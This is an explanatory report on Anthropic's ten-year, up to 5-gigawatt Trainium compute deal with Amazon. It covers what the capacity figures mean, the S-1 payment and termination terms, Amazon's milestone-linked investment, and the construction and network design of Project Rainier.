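# Anthropic's commitment to up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (April 2026)

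## What are Trainium chips, and why is computing capacity counted in gigawatts?

On 20 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In exchange it secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity for training and running Claude, mainly on Trainium chips, which Amazon designs.

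AWS, Amazon's cloud business, dates from 2006. It runs data centres around the world and rents out the computers in them, which customers use over the internet instead of buying their own. Anthropic rents AWS computers to build and run Claude, and it also offers Claude to other AWS customers through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to models from several developers. Amazon says more than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS.

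### What an accelerator does

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with incoming text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running batches of text through the model, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. A training run ends, but the computing needed for inference grows with every new user.

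Both jobs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, estimates that training a leading model takes about 10²⁵ multiply-and-add steps. An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) does this arithmetic slowly, because its designers built it to work through long sequences of varied instructions and gave only a small part of the chip to multiplication. An accelerator is less versatile, with much of its area given to arithmetic units that perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, and to the memory that supplies those numbers. Google's first accelerator, the TPU v1, performed 29 times as much neural-network inference as a CPU, with 80 times the energy efficiency, according to figures Peake takes from a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson.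 The best-known accelerators today are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Trainium is Amazon's accelerator.

Fast multiplication helps only if the numbers arrive from memory in time, and the two phases of inference differ sharply in this respect. Prefill processes the whole prompt in one pass, while decode produces the answer one token at a time. If a chip processes n tokens together against a table of d × d parameters, it performs n × d² multiply-and-add steps and fetches d² parameters from memory, which is n steps per parameter fetched. During training and prefill, n runs into the thousands, and the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit. During decode for a single user, n is 1, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time idle, waiting for data from memory. Operators raise n by decoding for many users at once, although the chip must still fetch each user's stored conversation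 separately.

Amazon's newest hardware, Trainium3SR, which AWS announced on 1 December 2026, runs prefill on the Trainium3 chip and decode on a companion chip with its memory on the same piece of silicon. Amazon's own model Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the companion chip, as Dotson reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026).

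A large model needs far more than one accelerator. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, according to the data-sheet value in *Methodology*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so a single H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ steps. A hundred thousand H100s could in theory finish in a little over a day, but in practice would take much longer.

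Inference also requires several chips, because the model has to fit in memory. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, those parameters fill 1,100 gigabytes, and Nvidia's B300 accelerator holds 288. Just storing the model therefore takes at least four B300s.

Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so builders pack the chips close together in tall cabinets called racks. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Amazon's counterpart is the UltraServer, a group of Trainium chips linked fast enough to work as one large machine. Packing chips closely also concentrates the demand for electricity and cooling, which is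 one reason AI data centres differ from older ones.

### Why Amazon designs its own chips

Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, designs both Trainium and Graviton. Graviton is a CPU for general-purpose work such as running databases and websites. The Anthropic deal covers tens of millions of Graviton cores, which are the independent processors on each chip. Trainium is an accelerator that customers use for inference as well as training, despite its name. The deal includes Trainium2; Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026; and Trainium4, which AWS expects to put into production in the second half of 2027.

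Amazon develops Trainium rather than buying all its accelerators from Nvidia mainly to reduce costs. A cloud company that buys a finished chip also pays the chipmaker's profit, and Xie and colleagues describe the markups of Amazon's competitors as huge. In a letter to shareholders published in April 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that Trainium2 gave about 30% better price-performance (computation per dollar) than comparable GPUs. He expected Trainium, once in use at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to its operating margin, compared with running inference on other companies' chips.

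Those figures come from the seller, and the savings are a forecast. Jassy does have a precedent in Graviton, the CPU Amazon introduced in 2018. Before then, virtually all CPU work ran on Intel chips. By his account, 98% of the thousand largest customers of AWS's server-rental service now use Graviton, which offers up to 40% better price-performance than Intel-type processors.

The saving depends on volume, because Amazon has to pay for designing an accelerator and writing its software whether it makes ten thousand chips or a million. Customers with programs tuned for Nvidia's GPUs also need to do substantial work to move them. A developer that needs enormous computing capacity and has engineers willing to write code for an unfamiliar chip is therefore valuable to Amazon, both as a buyer and as a source of advice on the next design. AWS still buys from Nvidia as well. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*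 (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS chief executive Matt Garman plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years.

### Amazon and Anthropic before April 2026

Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021, but early in 2023 it took $300 million from Google and made Google its "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*). On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider. Amazon said Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS and to train future models on Trainium and on Inferentia, a separate Amazon chip for inference. Amazon paid $1.25 billion at first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, Quartz reported. On 22 November 2024 Amazon announced another $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion, and Anthropic named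 AWS its primary training partner as well. By then Anthropic engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium and working with Annapurna's designers on later generations. In 2025 AWS opened Project Rainier, a very large Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic, and by April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic never used Trainium exclusively, and the S-1, the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, also listed Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

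### From chips to watts

When Anthropic announced the April deal, it gave the number of chips it was already using but measured the new capacity in gigawatts. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW.

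The commitment is counted in gigawatts partly because Anthropic's contract with Amazon is long. It runs from May 2026 to April 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Jassy said that chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years, and data centres more than thirty. Nobody knows today how many chips of which generation Anthropic will rent in 2034, but the two companies can agree on how much power those chips may draw.

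Electricity is also the hardest part of the supply to speed up. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which describes a report by the International Energy Agency, says that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with the growth of AI data centres. Companies therefore reserve power and buildings first and choose the chips later. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that its strategy is to secure data-centre capacity early and put off larger purchases of accelerators. Some of its power and data-centre arrangements outside the Amazon deal run for 20 years, while its leases of chip equipment from Broadcom run for five, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). AWS also measures its growth in gigawatts. Jassy wrote that it added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double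 its total by the end of 2027.

Gigawatts measure the power chips draw, not how much computation they do. Garman described Trainium4 as twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If that holds in service, a gigawatt of Trainium4 will do roughly twice the work of a gigawatt of Trainium3, so the amount of computation 5 gigawatts can support depends heavily on when the capacity arrives.

It also depends on where one measures the power. The smallest figure is the rated power of the accelerator chip alone. The server around the chip also contains CPUs, memory and networking parts. IT power includes the servers plus the switches and management computers between them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity.

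Epoch AI has estimated how much power a data centre draws at peak operation relative to the power of its chips, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system. It puts server power at 1.53 times chip power, and IT power at 1.14 times server power. Facility power is 1.4 times IT power in a typical AI data centre, but Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 1,530 watts of server power, 1,740 watts of IT power and 2,090 watts of facility power in an Amazon data centre, or about 2,440 watts of facility power in a typical one.

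The table applies the Amazon ratios to 5 GW. Each row takes the headline figure to mean something different.

| If "5 GW" means | Chips alone (GW) | Servers (GW) | All IT equipment (GW) | Whole facility (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 5.0 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Server power | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| IT power | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Facility power | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The same headline figure could therefore mean 2.4 GW of chips or more than twice that. These numbers are approximate, because Trainium servers may have more or less overhead than the Nvidia system used for the estimates. The cost per gigawatt also depends on the definition. In Epoch AI's model, the capital cost of a data centre is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

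Neither company defined the term when it announced the deal. IT power and facility power are both plausible readings, and at Amazon's assumed ratio between the two, the choice changes the amount of hardware by about a fifth. Amazon wrote of up to 5 GW "of current and future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips", which taken literally would mean chip power. That reading is hard to believe because it would require about 10.5 GW of facility power for one customer, more than two and a half times what AWS added for all its customers in 2025.

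All these figures are also maximums. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT capacity, or 20.4 GW counted as facility power, but such sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

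## What did Anthropic and Amazon agree, and how binding is it?

Anthropic and Amazon each published an announcement on 20 April 2026, but neither published the contract. Anthropic disclosed its main financial terms six months later in the S-1, and in the amendments it filed in November. The announcements are the better source for what Amazon expects to supply and when, and the S-1 for what Anthropic has to pay.

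### The two announcements

The companies agreed on the outline and differed in some details:

| | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to 5 GW of "new capacity" | Up to 5 GW of current and future Trainium generations |
| Spending | More than $100 billion over ten years | The same |
| Accelerators | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later generations | The same |
| Graviton | Included, with no quantity | Tens of millions of cores |
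| Arrivals in 2026 | Trainium2 in the second quarter, Trainium3 later, nearly 1 GW in total by year-end | "Significant" Trainium3 capacity, with no figure |
| Inference abroad | Expansion in Asia and Europe | The same |
| Amazon's investment | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion later | The same, with the later money tied to "certain commercial milestones" |

The capacity of up to 5 GW is probably in addition to the million or more Trainium2 chips that Anthropic was already using, rather than a total that includes them. Anthropic called the capacity "new" in its announcement, though not in the opening sentence. In May, it again described "up to five gigawatts of new capacity" from Amazon in its Series H funding release, which GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also published. Amazon did not call the capacity new, but nothing in its announcement contradicts Anthropic's description.

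In their announcements, both companies describe the capacity as "up to" 5 GW and Anthropic's spending as "more than" a stated dollar amount. This wording sets a minimum for the spending but only a maximum for the capacity, so Amazon could supply 3 GW over the ten years without contradicting either announcement.

Anthropic expected "meaningful compute" within three months and nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. The 1 GW figure probably excludes the chips it was already using, because both times Anthropic mentioned it, it was describing capacity still to come online. Neither company gave a date for the remaining 4 GW or so. Most of that will presumably use Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, or later chips. Anthropic has the option to buy chips released after Trainium4 as they become available, but has not promised to.

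Anthropic committed to spend money on "AWS technologies", a term that covers Graviton as well as Trainium. Jassy called the deal a commitment to run Anthropic's models on Trainium for the next decade, but in the same announcement Anthropic described a "diversified hardware strategy" that spreads its work across a range of chips. AWS remained Anthropic's primary provider, but neither company called it the only one. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* went further than the announcement when it described the arrangement as locking Anthropic into Trainium chips through Trainium4.

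Under the agreement, Anthropic also planned to offer its full developer service, the Claude Platform, inside AWS. Companies would be able to use it through their existing AWS accounts, with the same access controls and a single bill. AWS customers could already use Claude models through Bedrock, but without all the features of Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic corrected its announcement the next day to make clear that the service was still "coming soon".

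Anthropic said it made the deal to meet demand. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company acknowledged that consumer growth had hurt reliability and performance for people on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours. A shortage of accelerators affects those hours first, because that is when requests arrive faster than the chips can process them. Anthropic planned to use some of the added capacity for Claude in Bedrock. The expansion in Asia and Europe was meant to serve its growing number of customers outside the United States.

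### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, put the spending with Amazon at a minimum of $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

Anthropic owes this minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to the S-1, as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference (the true-up), subject to certain adjustments and exceptions.

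To illustrate with invented spending figures, suppose Anthropic spends $12 billion a year with Amazon for four years. Another supplier's chips then turn out to be cheaper, so Anthropic cuts its Amazon spending to $7 billion a year for the remaining six, for a total of $90 billion. The minimum is $110 billion, so Anthropic owes the $20 billion difference as a true-up, for which it receives no computing. It therefore pays $110 billion for $90 billion worth of computing, about 22% more than the agreed price.

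The true-up can also influence where Anthropic buys. Suppose the contract is about to end, Anthropic is $10 billion short of the minimum, and it needs computing that Amazon would supply for $10 billion and a competitor for $7 billion. Buying from Amazon would cost $10 billion, while buying from the competitor would cost $17 billion, because Anthropic would also owe Amazon a $10 billion true-up. A buyer that expects to fall short will pay Amazon the same amount either way, so a competitor would have to charge almost nothing to win the work.

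This pressure disappears if Anthropic expects to pass the minimum anyway, which looks likely at its present rate of spending. Sean divides the $110.0 billion evenly and gets about $11.0 billion a year, or $2.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs with all its suppliers were $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The minimum would start to matter if demand for Claude fell a long way, or if Anthropic moved most of its work to other suppliers.

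The public figure for the Amazon contract is a total for the whole ten years. The average of $11.0 billion a year is Sean's arithmetic, not an instalment in the contract. What Anthropic owes would also depend on how often the companies compare its spending with the minimum. Suppose they compared it with $11 billion every year, and Anthropic spent $5 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the second. Anthropic would owe $6 billion after the first year, even though its spending over both years matched the combined minimum. If the companies made a single comparison in 2036, it would owe nothing extra for the slow start. Slow starts are common in this business because spending depends on when new data centres open.

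Anthropic also pays AWS and the other large cloud companies a fee when customers buy Claude through them. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) counts those fees separately from the minimum commitments, so the $110.0 billion does not cover everything Anthropic will pay Amazon over the decade.

### When Anthropic can leave

Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not cure it. A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of much of what it agreed to buy. Curing it means fixing it, normally within a set period after the other side complains. A few days of unreliable service would be unlikely to qualify as a material breach. A drop in demand for Claude or a better chip from another company would not qualify, because neither is a failure by Amazon.

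Some of Anthropic's other contracts are easier to leave. It can cancel parts of its Microsoft contract that cover undelivered capacity, and it can end its agreements with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments either carries termination rights that Anthropic or a supplier can exercise or depends on conditions not yet met. Based on its reported terms, the Amazon contract appears to be part of the remaining $681.6 billion, which has no such rights or conditions.

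The S-1 is preliminary, and according to its cover, the information in it may change. The Amazon figure was $110.0 billion in the October filing and in the amendment of 2 November, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same figure for the amendment of 10 November. But Anthropic's minimum with Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the first amendment. A later change to the prospectus would not change the Amazon contract itself, which the companies signed in April.

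Zinner adds that a minimum commitment gives Amazon a right to payment but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will be able to pay. If Anthropic's business failed, Amazon would have a claim that Anthropic couldn't pay in full. The contract's reliability therefore depends on Anthropic's finances, which are strong for now. Sean puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, against $69.8 billion due to all suppliers over the following twelve months.

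### What Amazon has to deliver

Much less is public about Amazon's obligations. Its announcement ended with a legal notice warning that actual results could differ from its expectations, including on "expected compute capacities" and the "delivery timing of Trainium chips". Amazon listed energy prices, tariffs and the supply of memory chips among the possible causes. It also included "commit" and "deliver" in its list of words that mark a statement as a forecast. American companies routinely attach such notices, so this one doesn't indicate special doubt about Trainium, but it does mean that the April schedule can't be taken as a guarantee.

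Any binding schedule would be in the contract under which AWS supplies computing to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 by group, and the list includes no such contract. It does include a chip lease, a credit agreement, two office leases and five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google. Investors can therefore read how Amazon finances Anthropic, with passages missing, but they have only Anthropic's summary of the chip supply terms.

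US securities rules let a company black out details in its exhibits that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Anthropic used this rule to withhold prices per "pod" of chips, several of the prices at which loans convert into shares, and the units of capacity that determine when Amazon's further investment becomes available. The units might have shown what the two companies mean by a gigawatt.

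The published terms are hardest to interpret when Amazon delivers capacity late or not at all. The phrase "regardless of actual usage" clearly covers chips that stand ready while Anthropic has no work for them, but it is unclear what happens if Amazon has not installed the chips. Sean argues that a minimum commitment becomes revenue only as the cloud company builds, powers and hands over each block of capacity. His clearest evidence is the Microsoft contract, which gives Anthropic an explicit right to cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Neither he nor Zinner describes a matching right in the Amazon contract.

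The adjustments and exceptions to the true-up may also protect Anthropic if Amazon supplies too little capacity. Suppose Amazon supplied only enough for Anthropic to spend $70 billion in ten years. If the exceptions lowered the minimum to match, Anthropic would owe nothing more. Without such an exception, the true-up formula would require Anthropic to pay another $40 billion for computing it had wanted and could not get. A large buyer would be unlikely to agree to that knowingly, so the agreement probably includes some protection against it. It is not known how strong that protection is or how long a delay would have to be to trigger it.

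Ending the contract would be a poor substitute for such protection. Anthropic would first have to show that the delay was a material breach, which depends on delivery duties that neither company has published. It would then risk losing the Amazon capacity that Claude already ran on, just when it was short of computing power. In most disputes over delay, Anthropic would probably do better to keep the contract and press for a lower minimum or more chips.

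### Money that depends on capacity

Amazon's further investment is also linked to capacity. In April, Amazon said the investment depended on "certain commercial milestones", which are computing capacity milestones in the companies' commercial agreements, according to Zinner's account of the S-1. Each time Anthropic reaches one, another $5 billion becomes available, up to a total of $15 billion. Anthropic then decides whether to draw the money.

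The capacity units are blacked out, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether a $5 billion step requires half a gigawatt or two gigawatts. It is also unclear whether a milestone counts capacity that Anthropic has ordered or capacity that Amazon has switched on. If orders count, the arrangement rewards Anthropic for buying more from AWS. If working capacity counts, Anthropic's access to the money depends partly on how fast Amazon builds, and a late data centre would delay both the chips and the money. Rijo describes Anthropic's supplier financing in general as tied partly to "how many chips arrive", which favours the second reading but doesn't settle it.

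The agreements cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12%, although Amazon can waive the cap. After Anthropic's public offering, Amazon is to receive shares when Anthropic draws on the financing. Any amount that would take Amazon's stake above 12% remains an interest-free loan, held as notes that can convert into shares later. The shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so reaching a capacity milestone does not give Amazon more say in how Anthropic is run.

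The cap has already kept $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes held by Amazon from converting into shares, because conversion would have taken Amazon past 12%. Those notes correspond to about 1.84 billion shares, based on the values Cape Fear Advisors reports.

The public offering makes only a little room under Amazon's 12% cap. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. When other investors buy new shares, Amazon's percentage falls, so it can take more shares before reaching 12% again. If Amazon stood exactly at the cap before the offering, it could add about 109 million shares afterwards, worth roughly $8 billion at the middle of the price range. Even if all of those shares came from converting the new financing and none from converting the old notes, about $7 billion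 of the $15 billion would remain as loans. Later share issues would make more room, and a waiver of the cap would remove the problem.

An interest-free loan is initially almost as useful to Anthropic as a share sale, but Anthropic has to repay any note that does not convert into shares. When the older notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what AWS owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, a method lawyers call set-off.

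### Why $20 billion became $15 billion

In April both companies wrote of up to $20 billion in later investment, but the S-1 gives up to $15 billion because Amazon has already paid the other $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) traces the difference through Amazon's quarterly report (10-Q) for the second quarter of 2026. During that quarter, Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's Series G preferred stock, which was the immediate investment announced in April, and another $5 billion into Series H preferred stock. Amazon reported that the Series H purchase left $15 billion available under a facility capped at $20 billion. Newsquawk's headline, *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, gives the same total for the quarter.

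Amazon has not reduced the offer it made in April. The April announcements implied a possible total of $33 billion, made up of the $8 billion Amazon had invested earlier, $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later. By 30 June Amazon had invested $18 billion, and the remaining $15 billion would bring the total to the same $33 billion.

Amazon's purchase of Series H stock is weak evidence that any capacity had arrived. Amazon's April wording tied the whole $20 billion to milestones, so Anthropic may have reached the first one within about ten weeks of the announcement. But Amazon may equally have joined the round as other investors did, and the two companies may have agreed to subtract its $5 billion from the facility. The second explanation fits the timing better, because Anthropic was selling Series H shares to many investors in May and June, when the first of the new Trainium2 capacity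 was only just due.

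## What was Project Rainier, and how does the deal extend it?

Project Rainier is a large cluster of servers networked to work on the same job. Its main site is a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. The cluster included many of the more than one million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic was already using in April 2026.

### From cornfield to cluster

Amazon started looking for the site before it had invested in Anthropic. A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Amazon was talking to electric utilities, and a subsidiary of American Electric Power suggested farmland 15 miles west of South Bend. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May 2023, according to Weise and Metz's June 2025 New York Times article, *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI*. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* show that land clearing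 began in February 2024. That April the state announced an $11 billion campus, the largest planned capital investment in Indiana's history. The announcement, IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024), did not mention Anthropic or Rainier.

Amazon made the name Project Rainier public in December 2024, in *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024). It promised a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, with more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its then-current models.

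Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025 and could supply 398 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Filling them with working chips took longer. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reported in September that AWS had run into faults when assembling Trainium systems, and that its new campuses for Anthropic were probably not yet earning meaningful revenue. AWS opened the cluster on 29 October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips, all in the seven New Carlisle buildings, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

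By then the plan had grown from 16 buildings to about 30, on 1,200 acres. Weise and Metz describe local objections to Amazon's plan to build on a 10-acre wetland in the middle of the site, and to its request to pump out 2.2 million gallons of groundwater an hour for two years while it laid cables. State officials were investigating whether the pumping had dried up neighbours' wells.

Rainier also extends beyond Indiana to Mississippi and Pennsylvania, according to an unnamed source cited in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

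### Half a million chips or a million?

Press reports give two sizes for Rainier because they confuse the cluster with all the Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses. In Amazon's *Earnings Call Transcript* (30 October 2025), Jassy put Rainier at nearly 500,000 chips and separately said he expected Claude to be on more than a million by the end of the year. Albergotti attributed the whole million to Rainier. Jassy himself did not keep the two figures clearly separate on the same call. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying 'A Lot Of Nvidia,' AI Chip Innovation* quotes him describing Rainier as a project in which Anthropic trained the next Claude on 500,000 chips, going to a million by year-end.

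The performance figure in Albergotti's article has the same problem. Ron Diamant, Trainium's head architect, gave it as 1,300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). Amazon rates a 16-chip server at 20.8 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or 1.3 petaflops per chip. At that rate, 1,300 exaflops is the peak output of a million chips, about twice as many as Rainier had when it opened.

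| Date | Trainium2 chips | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | Project Rainier at its opening |
| February 2026 | More than 500,000 | Project Rainier |
| February 2026 | 1.4 million | All chips delivered to AWS, for every customer |
| April 2026 | More than 1 million | All of Anthropic's use |

The February figures come from Amazon's quarterly results and the April one from Anthropic.

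Rainier probably had many more chips by April than the earlier figure of "more than 500,000" suggests. MarketBeat reported in February that Jassy expected the number to keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that nine more buildings had started up at New Carlisle by 23 March 2026, raising the campus to 910 MW of IT power and 2.3 times its earlier computing capacity. If AWS filled them the way it filled the first seven, the campus alone held about a million Trainium2 chips when the deal was announced, and most of Anthropic's chips were there. The real number may be lower, because AWS may also have put ordinary CPU servers and Nvidia systems on the campus, as Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) expected in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*.

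### How the chips become one machine

Patel and colleagues describe a server with 16 Trainium2 chips, made up of eight flat trays holding two chips each and one tray of CPUs. The chips form a 4 × 4 grid, and copper wiring connects each chip directly to four others at 128 gigabytes a second per link. The grid's edges wrap around, so the last chip in a row also connects directly to the first. Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between.

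Four servers in two neighbouring racks make an UltraServer of 64 chips. Each chip gains two more links, to chips in other servers, at 64 gigabytes a second each. This gives it six neighbours and a total bandwidth of 4 × 128 + 2 × 64 = 640 gigabytes a second. Amazon calls these links, both inside and between the four servers, NeuronLink.

Patel and colleagues put each New Carlisle building at 65 MW of IT power. Half a million chips in seven buildings is about 70,000 chips, or 1,100 UltraServers, per building. At about 48 kilowatts each, those UltraServers would draw about 53 MW, leaving some power for network switches and other equipment. The whole cluster had about 7,800 UltraServers when it opened. Amazon describes it as having "tens of thousands" of them, which is too many even for a million chips.

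A second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the UltraServers. EFA is AWS's version of Ethernet, the standard technology for wiring computers together. Cables run from each server to a switch in the same rack, and more layers of switches join the racks, the buildings and the data centres. EFA can connect any number of chips, but it gives each chip in an UltraServer only 25 gigabytes a second, about a twenty-fifth of what NeuronLink provides.

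### Why training strains the network

Training a large model on one UltraServer would take too long, so engineers put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy different text. Each copy computes how its parameters should change. The copies then average these changes and update their parameters. No chip can start the next batch until the averaging has finished.

Splitting a single matrix multiplication across chips requires them to exchange data constantly, so engineers keep that work inside the UltraServer, on NeuronLink. The averaging happens only once per step, so it can go over EFA, although it is still slow.

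If each UltraServer holds one copy of a trillion-parameter model and each parameter's change takes two bytes, each of the 64 chips handles about 31 gigabytes of changes. With the standard averaging method, a chip sends roughly twice that, 62.5 gigabytes, which takes 2.5 seconds over EFA. It would take a tenth of a second at NeuronLink's speed. Over 100,000 steps, the EFA exchanges add up to almost three days. Engineers can reduce this delay by starting to send results while the chips are still computing.

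Adding chips doesn't remove the delay. Suppose the computing in each step takes 20 seconds and the averaging takes 2.5, for a total of 22.5. With ten times as many chips sharing the same batch, the computing falls to 2 seconds, but each chip still has to send the same amount of data. The step now takes 4.5 seconds, so ten times the hardware makes training only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Amazon acknowledged when it announced Rainier that a larger cluster does not by itself shorten training.

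Patel and colleagues doubted in 2024 that Anthropic could average changes efficiently across 400,000 chips. They thought this would require large advances in asynchronous training, which lets groups of chips continue without waiting for results from the others. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still rated Amazon's EFA network behind its competitors, although its newest version had improved.

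Chip failures also cause delays. The direct links between chips make an UltraServer cheap to wire, but if one of its 64 chips fails, the other 63 can do no useful work until AWS repairs it or the job moves elsewhere.

Distance adds further delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, several hundred times the 6.5 microseconds that Patel and colleagues give for a data packet on EFA. This delay favours a single campus for the largest runs. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its work with Amazon on chips and data centres, told Weise and Metz that having so much computing power in one spot would allow "one big run".

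Inference puts much less load on the network. The 64 chips of an UltraServer have about 6,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with trillions of parameters at one byte each. An UltraServer can therefore answer requests without communicating with any other, and it makes little difference which campus it is on.

### What Anthropic runs on Rainier

Anthropic has described its use of the chips only in general terms. In April 2026 it wrote that it used its more than one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude", without naming a model or saying how it split the chips between training and serving. According to MarketBeat, Amazon's Andy Jassy said in February 2026 that Anthropic was training its next model on Trainium2 through Rainier and that the work had gone well, but he didn't name the model either.

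Albergotti's article from October 2025 gives the best account of how Anthropic divided the chips between serving users and training. Most of the chips served users. In the evening, when fewer people were using Claude, Anthropic switched some of them to training runs, which it paused the next day as requests picked up. This arrangement keeps expensive chips busy around the clock, but a run that stops every morning takes longer to finish. Eight weeks earlier, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had expected Anthropic to use three AWS campuses, with over 1.3 GW of IT capacity in total, only for training. Albergotti's article describes the cluster at its opening, and Anthropic may have divided the chips differently as more buildings came online.

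### Working with Annapurna Labs

Anthropic has also helped develop the chips it rents. Weise and Metz report that Annapurna Labs worked with Anthropic engineers on Trainium2 and tailored it to very large sites such as New Carlisle.

Much of the joint work is on software. A kernel is a small program that specifies how a chip carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Most customers rely on the kernels that come with AWS's Neuron software, but Anthropic said in November 2024 that it was writing its own and contributing to Neuron. Patel and colleagues found Neuron unreliable for complex models at the time, but AWS gives customers access to the chip's full instruction set, so Anthropic's programmers could bypass the faulty parts.

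Anthropic also tells Annapurna how the chips perform when training Claude, and Annapurna uses this feedback to design later chips. By April 2026, according to Amazon, the two engineering teams were in contact almost daily, on matters ranging from small optimisations to the architecture of the next chips.

Outside analysts have suggested two design decisions that Anthropic changed, though neither company has published an example. Trainium2's designers had a fixed number of data lanes per chip to divide between NeuronLink and EFA. They could link either 32 chips at equal speed in every direction or 64 chips with slower links in one direction. Patel and colleagues think Amazon and Anthropic settled on 64 as a compromise, because large models benefit more from the bigger group. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe Anthropic was also heavily involved in a later system that connects the chips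 through switches, so any chip can send data to any other without routing it through neighbouring chips.

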